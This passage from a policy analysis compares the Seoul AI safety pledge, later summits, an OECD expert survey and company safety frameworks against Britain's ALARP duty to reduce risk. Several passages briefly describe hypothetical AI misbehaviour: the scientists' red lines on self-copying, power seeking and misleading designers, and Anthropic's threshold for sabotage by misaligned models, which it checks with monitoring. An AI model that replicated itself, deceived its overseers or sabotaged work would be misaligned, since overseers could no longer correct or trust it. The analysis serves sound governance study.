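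The companies also do not have to defend a decision to do no more, whereas a British operator would have to justify rejecting further safeguards. The companies promise to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give examples of intolerable situations, but they can do both without saying why they rejected a safeguard.

Finally, the companies set the limits themselves. The pledge refers to risks that "would be deemed intolerable" without specifying who decides. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would outline the thresholds at which risks would be deemed "by it" to be intolerable. The companies should seek outside input, but they don't need outside approval. A British operator, by contrast, cannot choose the upper limit or the duty that applies below it.

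Those who welcomed the pledge in May 2024 mostly described it as a limit on risk. The UK government said that companies would outline what they would do "to ensure thresholds are not surpassed". In the same announcement, Yoshua Bengio praised the companies for promising to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe". This goes slightly further, since a model can fall below an extreme level of risk and still be some way from safe. But Bengio was giving a short statement of welcome, and paragraph IV allows a company to resume work as soon as the residual risk is below the threshold.

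On balance, paragraphs II to V seem to require nothing once risk is below the threshold. The preamble requires a company to adopt certain practices whatever its level of risk, but the pledge as a whole does not require it to keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce that risk.

### Does the threshold describe risk before or after safeguards?

The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" in paragraph II has two possible meanings, and they give the threshold different jobs.

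The threshold may describe inherent risk, the risk a model poses before anyone applies safeguards. On this reading, a model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards, and the company may release it once they are adequate. The Frontier Model Forum defines capability thresholds this way, as capabilities at which models may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". In the UK government's announcement, Beth Barnes of METR likewise spoke of the point at which AI development would become unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation".

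The threshold may instead describe residual risk, which is the danger the model poses with its protections in place. On this reading, the company must not proceed if that risk crosses the threshold. Paragraph IV fits this reading better because it compares "residual risks" directly with the thresholds. Paragraph III does too, since safeguards can keep risk "within" a threshold only if the company includes their effect when it assesses the risk.

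The two readings can be combined if the threshold is a level of risk. Suppose a company's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a particular catastrophe. A model that would pose twice that risk without safeguards has reached the threshold in the sense of paragraph II. If safeguards cut the risk to half the limit, the residual risk is below the threshold in the sense of paragraph IV. The company uses the same limit to determine whether the model needs safeguards and whether those safeguards are sufficient.

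It is harder to judge whether risk is below the threshold when the threshold is a capability. A model that has crossed a capability threshold stays above it no matter how good its filter is, so the company needs another measure to decide whether the residual risk is low enough. The pledge includes no method for comparing a residual risk with a capability.

In practice, crossing the capability threshold triggers a requirement for safeguards. According to Koessler and colleagues, a company may go ahead if its model's capabilities are below the threshold, or if they are above it and the company has implemented adequate safety measures. Ziosi and colleagues observe that some developers treat thresholds as tripwires, at which they stop, while others treat them as ladders, with specified safeguards at each step.

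A ladder can require safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable if the company sets the first step low enough, so it may achieve some of what a middle region would. But each step specifies its protections in advance. The company owes no special protection below the first step, and between steps it doesn't have to consider whether another safeguard would be cheap and useful.

"Adequately" is the only word in paragraph II that could imply a stronger standard. If adequate mitigation meant all the mitigation a company could reasonably be expected to provide, the standard would be something like ALARP. Paragraphs IV and V suggest a narrower meaning, in which mitigation is adequate when it brings the risk below the threshold. The definition is then circular, because a risk is intolerable unless it is adequately mitigated, and mitigation is adequate when the risk is no longer intolerable.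 The definition avoids this circularity only if the threshold is defined independently of the safeguards.

Raman and colleagues would leave safeguards out of the assessment for some thresholds. In early 2025, they considered nearly all guardrails unreliable, because users could bypass them with cleverly worded prompts or remove them by retraining the model. The problem is worse for a model whose weights are public, since its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. Judging such a model without its guardrails would make the threshold a firm limit again, and would be stricter than the pledge, which lets companies count their mitigations. But even this stricter rule only determines where a company must stop, so a model that passed it could still carry risk that the company might easily remove.

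### An example

Suppose a company's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a given catastrophe, and it estimates the chance at 0.9 in 10,000 with its current safeguards. An engineer proposes a filter that would take a week to install and would occasionally refuse a harmless question, but would cut the chance by two-thirds, to 0.3 in 10,000.

If the threshold is only an upper limit, the company may release the model without the filter. It should monitor the model closely, because a small increase in risk would reach the limit. If an update raised the estimate to 1.2 in 10,000, the company would have to act. It could add the filter, which would lower the risk to 0.4 in 10,000, or choose a weaker safeguard that lowered it only to 0.99.

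If the pledge implies a middle region, the company has to consider the filter now, and it would struggle to justify rejecting one that is so effective and has such small drawbacks. The pledge would still not help the company decide a harder case, such as whether to add a filter that took a year to build and refused one harmless question in ten.

The preamble could require the filter at any level of risk, but only if the filter counts as current best practice. If most leading developers already used a similar filter, the company would struggle to explain why it had none. If the engineer had just invented the filter, the preamble would probably not require it.

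Under the British duty, the company would have to install the filter, because a week's work and a few mistaken refusals would hardly be grossly disproportionate to removing most of the remaining chance of a catastrophe. Once the filter had cut the risk to 0.3 in 10,000, the company would still have to look for other reasonable measures.

Having only an upper limit can also leave a more dangerous model safer than a less dangerous one. If the company had another model with a risk of 1.2 in 10,000 before filtering, it would have to add the filter to meet the limit, and the risk would fall to 0.4 in 10,000. The original model, at 0.9 in 10,000, needs no filter and would remain more than twice as risky. A duty that applied below the limit would require the filter on both.

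The company's estimate is also uncertain. Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer could compare either its average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold. Suppose the true figure could plausibly be three times higher or lower than the estimate of 0.9 in 10,000. The range would be 0.3 to 2.7 in 10,000, so a company that used the upper end would be over its limit and would have to act. With the filter, the range would be 0.1 to 0.9, entirely below the limit. Raman and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds with a margin of safety for such reasons. A margin makes the company stop sooner, but once the risk is below the adjusted threshold, paragraphs II to V again require nothing further of it.

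This is why it matters so much where the limit is set. If the company had set its limit at 0.8 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, it would have had to install the filter or something like it, even though the model, the danger and the cost would have been the same. Under the British duty, the company would have to install the filter with either limit, so a limit that was somewhat too lenient would do less harm.

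A single threshold also changes when the company considers cost. A British operator weighs cost each time it considers a safeguard. Koessler and colleagues list the cost of mitigation among the trade-offs that companies and regulators face when deciding how much risk to accept, along with the technology's benefits and the uncertainty of the estimates. If nothing applies below the threshold, the company weighs these trade-offs once, when it sets the threshold. If a cheap safeguard is invented later, paragraphs II to V give the company no reason to reconsider.

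The company may also be tempted to lower its estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can encourage artificially low estimates. If an analyst's figure is 1.1 in 10,000, a more optimistic assumption about how many people would misuse the model might reduce it to 0.9 in 10,000, and the company would not have to install the filter. The British duty weakens this incentive because a company at the lower figure would still have to install a safeguard that was cheap and effective.

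The pledge applies to the risks of "a model or system", so it would not limit the total risk even if each estimate were honest and each threshold sensible. If all twenty signatories ran one model each at 0.9 in 10,000, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 1 in 560 a year. With the filter on every model, it would be about 1 in 1,670. In both cases, every company could accurately report that it was below its threshold.

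## What came of the governments' promise to identify thresholds?

The summits, expert bodies and bilateral talks after Seoul had produced no shared threshold for severe AI risk by December 2026. The ministers had hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, but neither the draft nor the final statement from Paris contains any. Later government texts deal mainly with measuring what models can do and widening access to them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether a duty should apply below the intolerable line. The survey was run with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, but it records expert opinion, not government policy.

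### What "severe" means

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes the thresholds as points at which risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They concern a model's risk before safeguards are added. They mark where safeguards become necessary but do not specify how much risk may remain afterwards. The company pledge also requires residual risk to stay below the threshold.

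Suppose governments set the threshold at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an unprotected model contributes to a catastrophe, and a new model would pose a 5 in 10,000 chance. The model crosses the threshold, so it needs safeguards. Those safeguards might cut the risk to 2 in 10,000 or to 2 in 1,000,000. The threshold does not distinguish between these results, because it applies only to the unprotected model.

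What the statement requires depends on the word "appropriate", which the ministers did not define. If mitigations are appropriate only when a developer has done everything reasonably practicable, the statement hints at an ALARP duty. A more natural reading is that mitigations are appropriate if they stop the risk from being severe. In that case "severe" would also be a rough upper limit on residual risk, although the ministers attached no consequence to exceeding it.

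In practice, the ministers' threshold would work more like the British lower level than the upper one, since it separates models that need special attention from those that do not. The resemblance is limited, however, because HSE's figures refer to the risk people face with existing precautions in place, and its broadly acceptable level is very low. A model just short of posing "severe" risk could be far more dangerous than that.

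The ministers also addressed less severe risks. In paragraph 1.1 they called it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", and they encouraged developers and others to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". This covers even a model well below any threshold. But the ministers only encouraged this work, and they gave no test for when a developer has done enough.

Some early coverage made the promise sound stricter than it was. Computer Weekly (2024), a British trade publication, ran a headline about "red lines", which can suggest capabilities that would be unacceptable even with safeguards. It also described the thresholds as points at which risk would be "unacceptable without safeguards in place", which keeps the ministers' condition about safeguards.

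### From Seoul to Paris

The ministers expected AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to do part of the technical work. In November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch a network. All ten members had signed the Ministerial Statement. The network's mission statement described the institutes as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and that suggest solutions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

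The network's first text on risk was the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The EU's AI Office coordinated it with the UK, according to the European Commission, and members planned to discuss how to advance the work before the Paris summit.

The institutes came closer to a scheme of tolerable risk than the ministers had. They wrote that risk assessments should inform "proportionate and effective mitigation measures", for example by comparing the estimated risk with "tolerance levels or thresholds". They suggested defining risk tolerance in advance, so that each level of risk leads to a particular set of mitigations, and using example scenarios to show where the tolerance lies. Such a scheme could require more protection as risk rises, even at levels well below intolerable. The institutes also wanted developers and evaluators to repeat assessments regularly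 and keep monitoring models after deployment, which resembles the British requirement for periodic review.

But the institutes did not propose any levels. Members would "retain flexibility" over "risk-benefit trade-offs", so two of them could tolerate different amounts of risk from the same model, given the same evidence. "Proportionate" is also a milder test than gross disproportion. If a safeguard costs twice the value of the harm it would prevent, a developer could call it disproportionate, while a British operator whose plant posed a high risk to the public would probably have to install it. In their preamble, the institutes cited the company pledge and a separate Seoul agreement on cooperation in AI safety science, but not the Ministerial Statement, in which their own governments had promised to identify thresholds.

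The ministers' deadline expired when the AI Action Summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, the secretariat of the EU's Council had sent member states a draft of the summit's declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The draft commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there", but it does not mention thresholds.

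The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) leaves that passage unchanged. In the preceding paragraph, negotiators replaced a line about mapping AI governance with one that takes note of discussions in other international forums. On specific risks, the signatories promised only to keep addressing AI's effects on information integrity and to continue work on transparency. The statement contains no equivalent of an upper limit, a lower level or a duty between them.

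Governments may have exchanged proposals in private, since the ministers had spoken only of developing them "for consideration", but none appeared in the public text. Most of the companies, by contrast, had published their promised frameworks by November 2025.

The governments that had made the promise also did not all sign the Paris statement. The Canadian government's copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The list includes 21 of the 27 countries that signed in Seoul, but not Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom or the United States. The last two absences matter most, because Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and more than half of the companies that made the original pledge are American. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a report in an Indian environmental magazine, found that the summit had sidelined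 discussion of AI's risks.

### New Delhi and the turn to measurement

The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, won broader support. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Its passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. It does not refer to severe risks, thresholds or the Seoul summit.

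The nearest thing to a duty at lower levels of risk is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. It might help AI developers identify good practice, but it is "voluntary and non-binding", whereas British operators normally have to follow good practice.

Companies also made new promises in New Delhi. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two voluntary commitments that the Indian government announced. The first concerns publishing data on how people use AI, which could improve estimates of risk but does not limit the risk. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, traces how discussion at the summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. The next summit will be in Switzerland.

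The safety institutes' network had already changed direction in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported that the new name reflected a renewed focus on methods of testing and evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute became the network's coordinator.

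Members met in San Diego that month. The British institute reports in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that they agreed evaluators of AI models should decide in advance what a test is for, make results repeatable, state uncertainties and consider different languages and cultures. They left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how the characteristic under test could lead to harm in the real world.

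A risk threshold needs a theory of this kind. A test might show that a model can answer 80% of a set of expert questions about viruses, but that score cannot show whether the risk is severe unless someone has worked out how such answers could help a person cause harm. The institutes had a reason to hesitate, since some tests, such as public benchmarks of general ability, are not meant to measure risk. Even so, nearly two years after Seoul, the governments' experts had not settled a question that must be answered before any threshold can be set.

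In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. The French institute published a separate paper on evaluation with limited resources, which advised evaluators to begin by identifying the decision their work will inform and the results that would change the next step. If governments had agreed on a threshold, they would have settled part of that in advance. The guidance may help evaluators tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but somebody else still has to choose the threshold and decide what a developer must do above and below it.

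The International AI Safety Report could not supply the missing thresholds either. The ministers in Seoul had looked forward to its final publication before the Paris summit, as a source of shared evidence. Its advisory panel includes representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. But according to the report's *Second Key Update* (2025), it "does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach". Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* likewise describes the 2026 edition as a source of evidence without specific recommendations. Setting an upper limit, a lower level or an ALARP duty would mean deciding how much danger people should accept for the sake of AI's benefits, and the report is meant only to inform that decision.

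### Red lines

Some scientists had proposed limits before the Seoul summit took place. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on a list of red lines. Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place, though they note that no definition is universal. They summarise the scientists' list as follows:

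- **Self-copying and self-improvement.** A system should not be able to duplicate itself, or make itself more capable, unless people have expressly agreed and helped.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the chemical or biological weapons conventions.
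- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

Two months later, the ministers also named replication without human approval, deception, and help with chemical and biological weapons. They limited their concern about weapons to help for non-state actors, and did not name cyberattacks as a severe risk. The larger difference is that the ministers described dangers that call for safeguards, while the scientists described things that no system should do or be able to do.

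A red line is therefore a very strict upper limit. HSE allows an operator to continue if it can bring an intolerable risk back under the limit, but on Schuett and colleagues' definition, safeguards cannot make up for a forbidden capability. The list sets no lower limit and no duty to reduce smaller risks. A model that gave slight help to someone designing a weapon would not cross the line, which requires substantial help, even if its developer could remove the danger with a cheap filter. Somebody must also decide where each line falls, because the list uses words such as "substantially", "unduly" and "serious". Scientists drew up the list, and governments did not adopt it in Paris or New Delhi.

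### The talks between the United States and China

China, which has several leading AI companies, attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Ministerial Statement. Direct talks with Washington could in principle have brought it into the work on thresholds. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

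A channel for incidents is useful mainly once something has gone wrong. It might help keep a crisis from growing, and reports of past incidents could improve estimates of risk. The channel doesn't require a developer to stop at a certain level of risk or to reduce risk below that level.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported their differences. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

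This last agreement resembles a red line, since it would rule out making certain military decisions without human involvement, no matter how reliable the AI was. But it concerns how armed forces use AI, not how much risk a company's model may pose. It also rests on Bessent's account of a private conversation. The Seoul thresholds would need an agreed measure of risk or capability, and nothing in these reports suggests the leaders discussed one.

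### What experts said about ALARP

While governments were preparing for Paris, Schuett and colleagues asked experts what thresholds for advanced AI should look like. One of their statements, which matched the British duty almost exactly, was that when risk fell between the thresholds for broadly acceptable and unacceptable risk, AI companies should keep it as low as reasonably practicable, adding safeguards unless the costs were "grossly disproportionate to their benefits".

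The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024. The researchers invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished the survey. Those who gave their sector were spread fairly evenly across academia, government, business and civil society. About 31% lived in the United States, 16% in the United Kingdom and 14% in France.

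Participants rated 98 statements under 13 questions on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), where 0 meant "neither agree nor disagree". They could also choose "I don't know". A mean of 1 corresponds to "somewhat agree".

| Statement, in shortened form | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different types of harm should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
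| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable and needs no more mitigation | 0.91 |
| Between those levels, companies should keep risk ALARP | 0.90 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk threshold | 0.50 |
| There should be two tiers, for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk | 0.02 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
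| There should be a single threshold, for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

The mean of 0.90 for ALARP is just short of "somewhat agree". It is almost the same as the mean for a broadly acceptable level and clearly lower than the mean for an upper limit on risk. On average, the experts agreed most strongly that some risks are too high, but they also supported a duty to reduce risks below that limit.

The experts rated a simpler scheme than the British one. In the survey's wording, companies need no further mitigations once risk is below the lower level, whereas the British legal duty still applies below that level.

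### Do the answers contradict each other?

When Schuett and colleagues asked about two tiers, one for the upper limit and one for the lower level, the average answer was neutral, even though anyone who agrees with both levels and an ALARP duty between them appears to want two thresholds.

Part of the explanation may be that respondents took "two tiers" to mean exactly two. A person who wanted an upper limit, a lower level and a warning level in between could agree with the first three ideas and still reject a scheme with only two tiers. The mean of 0.50 for more than two tiers fits this explanation but is too low to show that most people had such a scheme in mind.

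Uncertainty probably accounts for some of the difference too. Of the answers on two tiers, 23.6% were "neither agree nor disagree", and 9.3% of participants said they did not know, both among the highest figures for any of the 98 statements. It is easier to agree that some risks are unacceptable, or that companies should add worthwhile safeguards, than to choose how many thresholds a complete system should have. Respondents may have approved of each part without considering how they would fit together.

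The published figures are averages for each statement, so they do not show how many of the people who supported ALARP also rejected two tiers. Because respondents could skip any statement, the averages may come from slightly different groups.

The answer on a single threshold, −0.67, does not necessarily mean that respondents rejected the Seoul pledge, under which a company only has to stay below an intolerable level. Respondents who wanted one upper limit for deaths and another for economic damage would also have rejected a single threshold, without necessarily wanting any duty below either limit. The strong support for separate thresholds for different harms suggests that some respondents reasoned this way. The Seoul pledge would satisfy them, since it lets companies set several thresholds. The ALARP statement is better evidence on the middle region because it describes the duty directly.

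A strict decision rule would forbid a company to deploy any system that exceeded a risk threshold. Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate the statement that companies should avoid such a rule because current risk estimates are unreliable. The mean score was zero, so the experts as a group neither backed the rule nor opposed it. They were much more willing to support a softer response, giving a mean score of 1.49 to the statement that companies should further scrutinise a system that exceeds a risk threshold.

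Wanting an upper limit without an automatic ban can be consistent, because a limit can prompt a closer look instead. HSE calls its own numerical limits guidelines. However, the experts favoured firmer consequences for dangerous capabilities. They supported pausing development and deployment when a system crosses a red line (1.27), or when it exceeds a capability threshold and the company has no adequate mitigations (0.83). Doubts about estimating risk (1.23) may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because respondents were almost as worried about the limits of capability tests (1.21).

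### Who would apply the duty?

The experts did not want AI companies to set thresholds alone, and the statement that they should had the lowest score in the survey, −1.43. Letting companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03, and leaving the task to governments alone scored −0.42. The experts preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, which scored 1.08.

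Respondents also wanted outsiders able to verify whether a system had exceeded a threshold (1.56) and governments able to enforce the consequences (1.46). These answers are closer to the British framework, which has a regulator and courts, than to the Seoul pledge. Respondents also supported repeating assessments at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a company releases a new version (1.30).

They were less sure how to choose the numbers. They modestly supported using expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about basing acceptable risk on what people already tolerate in everyday activities (−0.02), although HSE set its limit for workers in a similar way. Many also doubted whether thresholds from other industries would suit AI (0.82).

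Under an ALARP duty, somebody would have to decide which safeguards are worth having. Respondents agreed that it is still unclear which mitigations would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). They wanted companies to have incentives to improve their safeguards (1.20), but were lukewarm about giving companies the main responsibility for finding and applying adequate ones (0.48). Respondents were not asked who should decide whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, or whether the company should have to prove that it is.

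### How much weight can the survey bear?

Between 114 and 120 people responded to each statement about the number and arrangement of thresholds, fewer than a third of those invited. The sample was not random, and people with an interest in thresholds may have been more likely to reply. Schuett and colleagues call the results "suggestive rather than authoritative".

They also acknowledge that the questions may have steered people by implying that thresholds are desirable, since the survey did not cover whether thresholds are a suitable tool for governing AI. Four participants thought its format did not suit people who rejected its assumptions. The ALARP statement has a similar weakness because it presupposes two thresholds and covers only what should happen between them. An expert who wanted no thresholds had no obvious way to answer.

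The survey's terms were also a problem. It defined a threshold in general as a point above which "additional mitigations are deemed necessary", which is close to the ministers' use of "severe". It then asked about a threshold for "unacceptable" risk, which sounds more like a point at which to stop. Some respondents may have confused the two meanings. They also did not have to say how much they would make a company spend, so the support for ALARP does not show that they would accept a cost ten times greater than the benefit.

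The answers do not commit any government. About a quarter of respondents worked in the public sector, but those who agreed to be named did not necessarily represent their employers. The OECD's member governments did not vote on the findings. Schuett and colleagues published them in August 2025, six months after the summit at which ministers had hoped to consider proposals.

### The public consultation

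The OECD also ran a public consultation on its website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the survey. They answered six open-ended questions, and two analysts sorted the replies by theme. The counts for each point include only the people who raised it themselves, so others might also have agreed with it if asked.

Much of the discussion concerned training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure and so can serve as a simple legal threshold, but 25 participants called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted other thresholds alongside it. Nineteen suggested thresholds that combine capabilities with adequate mitigations. Fourteen pointed to the number of users or the setting in which a system operates, and 13 to the probability and severity of harm. One participant objected to using probabilities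 because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

The replies add little on the middle region, because the OECD asked what to require of systems that exceed a threshold, and none of the six questions covered what a developer should do about a system that stays below it. For systems that exceed a threshold, participants proposed continuous monitoring and testing (15 people), accountability and liability (13), detailed mitigation measures (10) and compulsory third-party evaluation (5).

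## What do company frameworks and the EU code of practice require below the threshold?

Anthropic's safety framework requires more of the company below its thresholds than the Seoul pledge does, but less than the British duty. The company must not weaken its existing safeguards, must publish regular reports on the remaining risk, and must try to match a better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at similar cost. It doesn't have to find and adopt every reasonable safeguard. The EU's code of practice has stricter rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and is backed by a regulator, but it doesn't require more safeguards once the risk is acceptable.

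### The early frameworks

Companies built their early frameworks around if-then commitments. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is typical. Under it, the company would make a model generally available only after an internal governance body had judged its safety case adequate for each critical capability level the model had reached. The body did not have to consider whether the company could cheaply add another safeguard.

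According to Collman and colleagues, none of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or described a process for estimating it. They wrote for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series and believe that building superintelligence with the field's current understanding would probably cause a disaster. Their complaint about the missing figures doesn't depend on that belief. A company that has not estimated its residual risk cannot know how far that risk is below a limit, or how much another safeguard would help.

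Collman and colleagues want a company to estimate the total risk of its approach and halt if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They also want it to work out what risk remains "after all available mitigations are applied", which is a more demanding starting point than ALARP.

Google did act before one of its models reached a critical threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's March 2025 report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place. The alert gave Google time to prepare for later models but did not necessarily make the current one safer.

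### Anthropic's current thresholds

Anthropic used to promise an upper limit much like the one in the Seoul pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

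Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks every leading developer should take. Anthropic uses the latter to guide its planning but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

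Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others pressed on with weak ones, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company concedes that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. It also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the old commitments.

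The current policy has four thresholds.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends to all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing safeguards, including filters and vetted access | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
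| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards at least as strong to a wider range of uses | Make a similar argument that also covers well-resourced groups |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not do so |
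| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields, above all AI itself | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse critical development work, and obtain outside review | Make strong arguments covering state-backed users, insiders and the models themselves |

These thresholds work mainly as separate triggers. Protection is enough when there is a strong argument that harm will not become "significantly more likely". A developer can therefore stop adding safeguards once it considers any remaining increase in risk insignificant, even if another filter would remove most of that increase.

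For sabotage by misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, the developer's safety argument can be simple while the risk is "merely plausible". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need closer monitoring, code review and tighter limits on what its models can access. Protection increases with danger, as it would in a middle region, but the developer can still stop adding protections when its argument is strong enough.

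Anthropic also suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. This would still not create a duty that applies between thresholds.

### What applies between the thresholds

Some of Anthropic's promises apply even when no model crosses a new threshold. The company will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time" against help with known weapons. When it describes a safeguard in a public report, it will either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes. It will also try hard to ensure that lasting changes "do not significantly increase the level of risk".

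Together, these promises make it hard for the company to weaken its safeguards quietly, but they do little to make it strengthen them, which the British requirement for periodic review would do.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for improving safeguards, goes further. The company describes its purpose as "raising the bar over time", and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot achieve it. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February 2026 to build an internal method of finding ways round the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who looked for such weaknesses in exchange for rewards. Anthropic reported that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

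A better way of finding weaknesses in a filter can reduce risk at any level, provided the company fixes what it finds. But the company describes what's in the roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments". It chooses the goals itself and doesn't have to explain why it left out another useful safeguard.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger in the report, the company analyses the residual risk and sets out plans to keep monitoring and mitigating it. If the company obtains a full external review, the reviewers must recommend ways of "further reducing identified risks". This comes close to the British question of what more the operator could do, but the policy does not require Anthropic to adopt the recommendations or to answer the other British question, why it has not already done more.

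Full external review is compulsory in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 report, the Trust had not asked for one.

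METR reviewed part of that report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

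### Matching a competitor's safeguards

The closest thing to an ALARP duty in Anthropic's policy is a short clause called "general upleveling". It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard than its own against the dangers it prioritises, and if Anthropic can introduce that safeguard at a cost or effort "comparable (or lower)" to the competitor's. Anthropic will then "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard".

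The clause does not depend on any threshold. If a competitor found a filter that cut the remaining risk by two-thirds, Anthropic would have to try to match it even if its own risk were already low. The cost condition adds to the company's duties here by identifying a safeguard it should pursue.

This clause is still much narrower than the British duty. An operator in Britain has to look for reasonable measures itself, while Anthropic can wait for a competitor to act. If every developer followed only this clause, none would have to act first. A company may also struggle to get strong evidence about a competitor's safeguards when developers keep the details secret.

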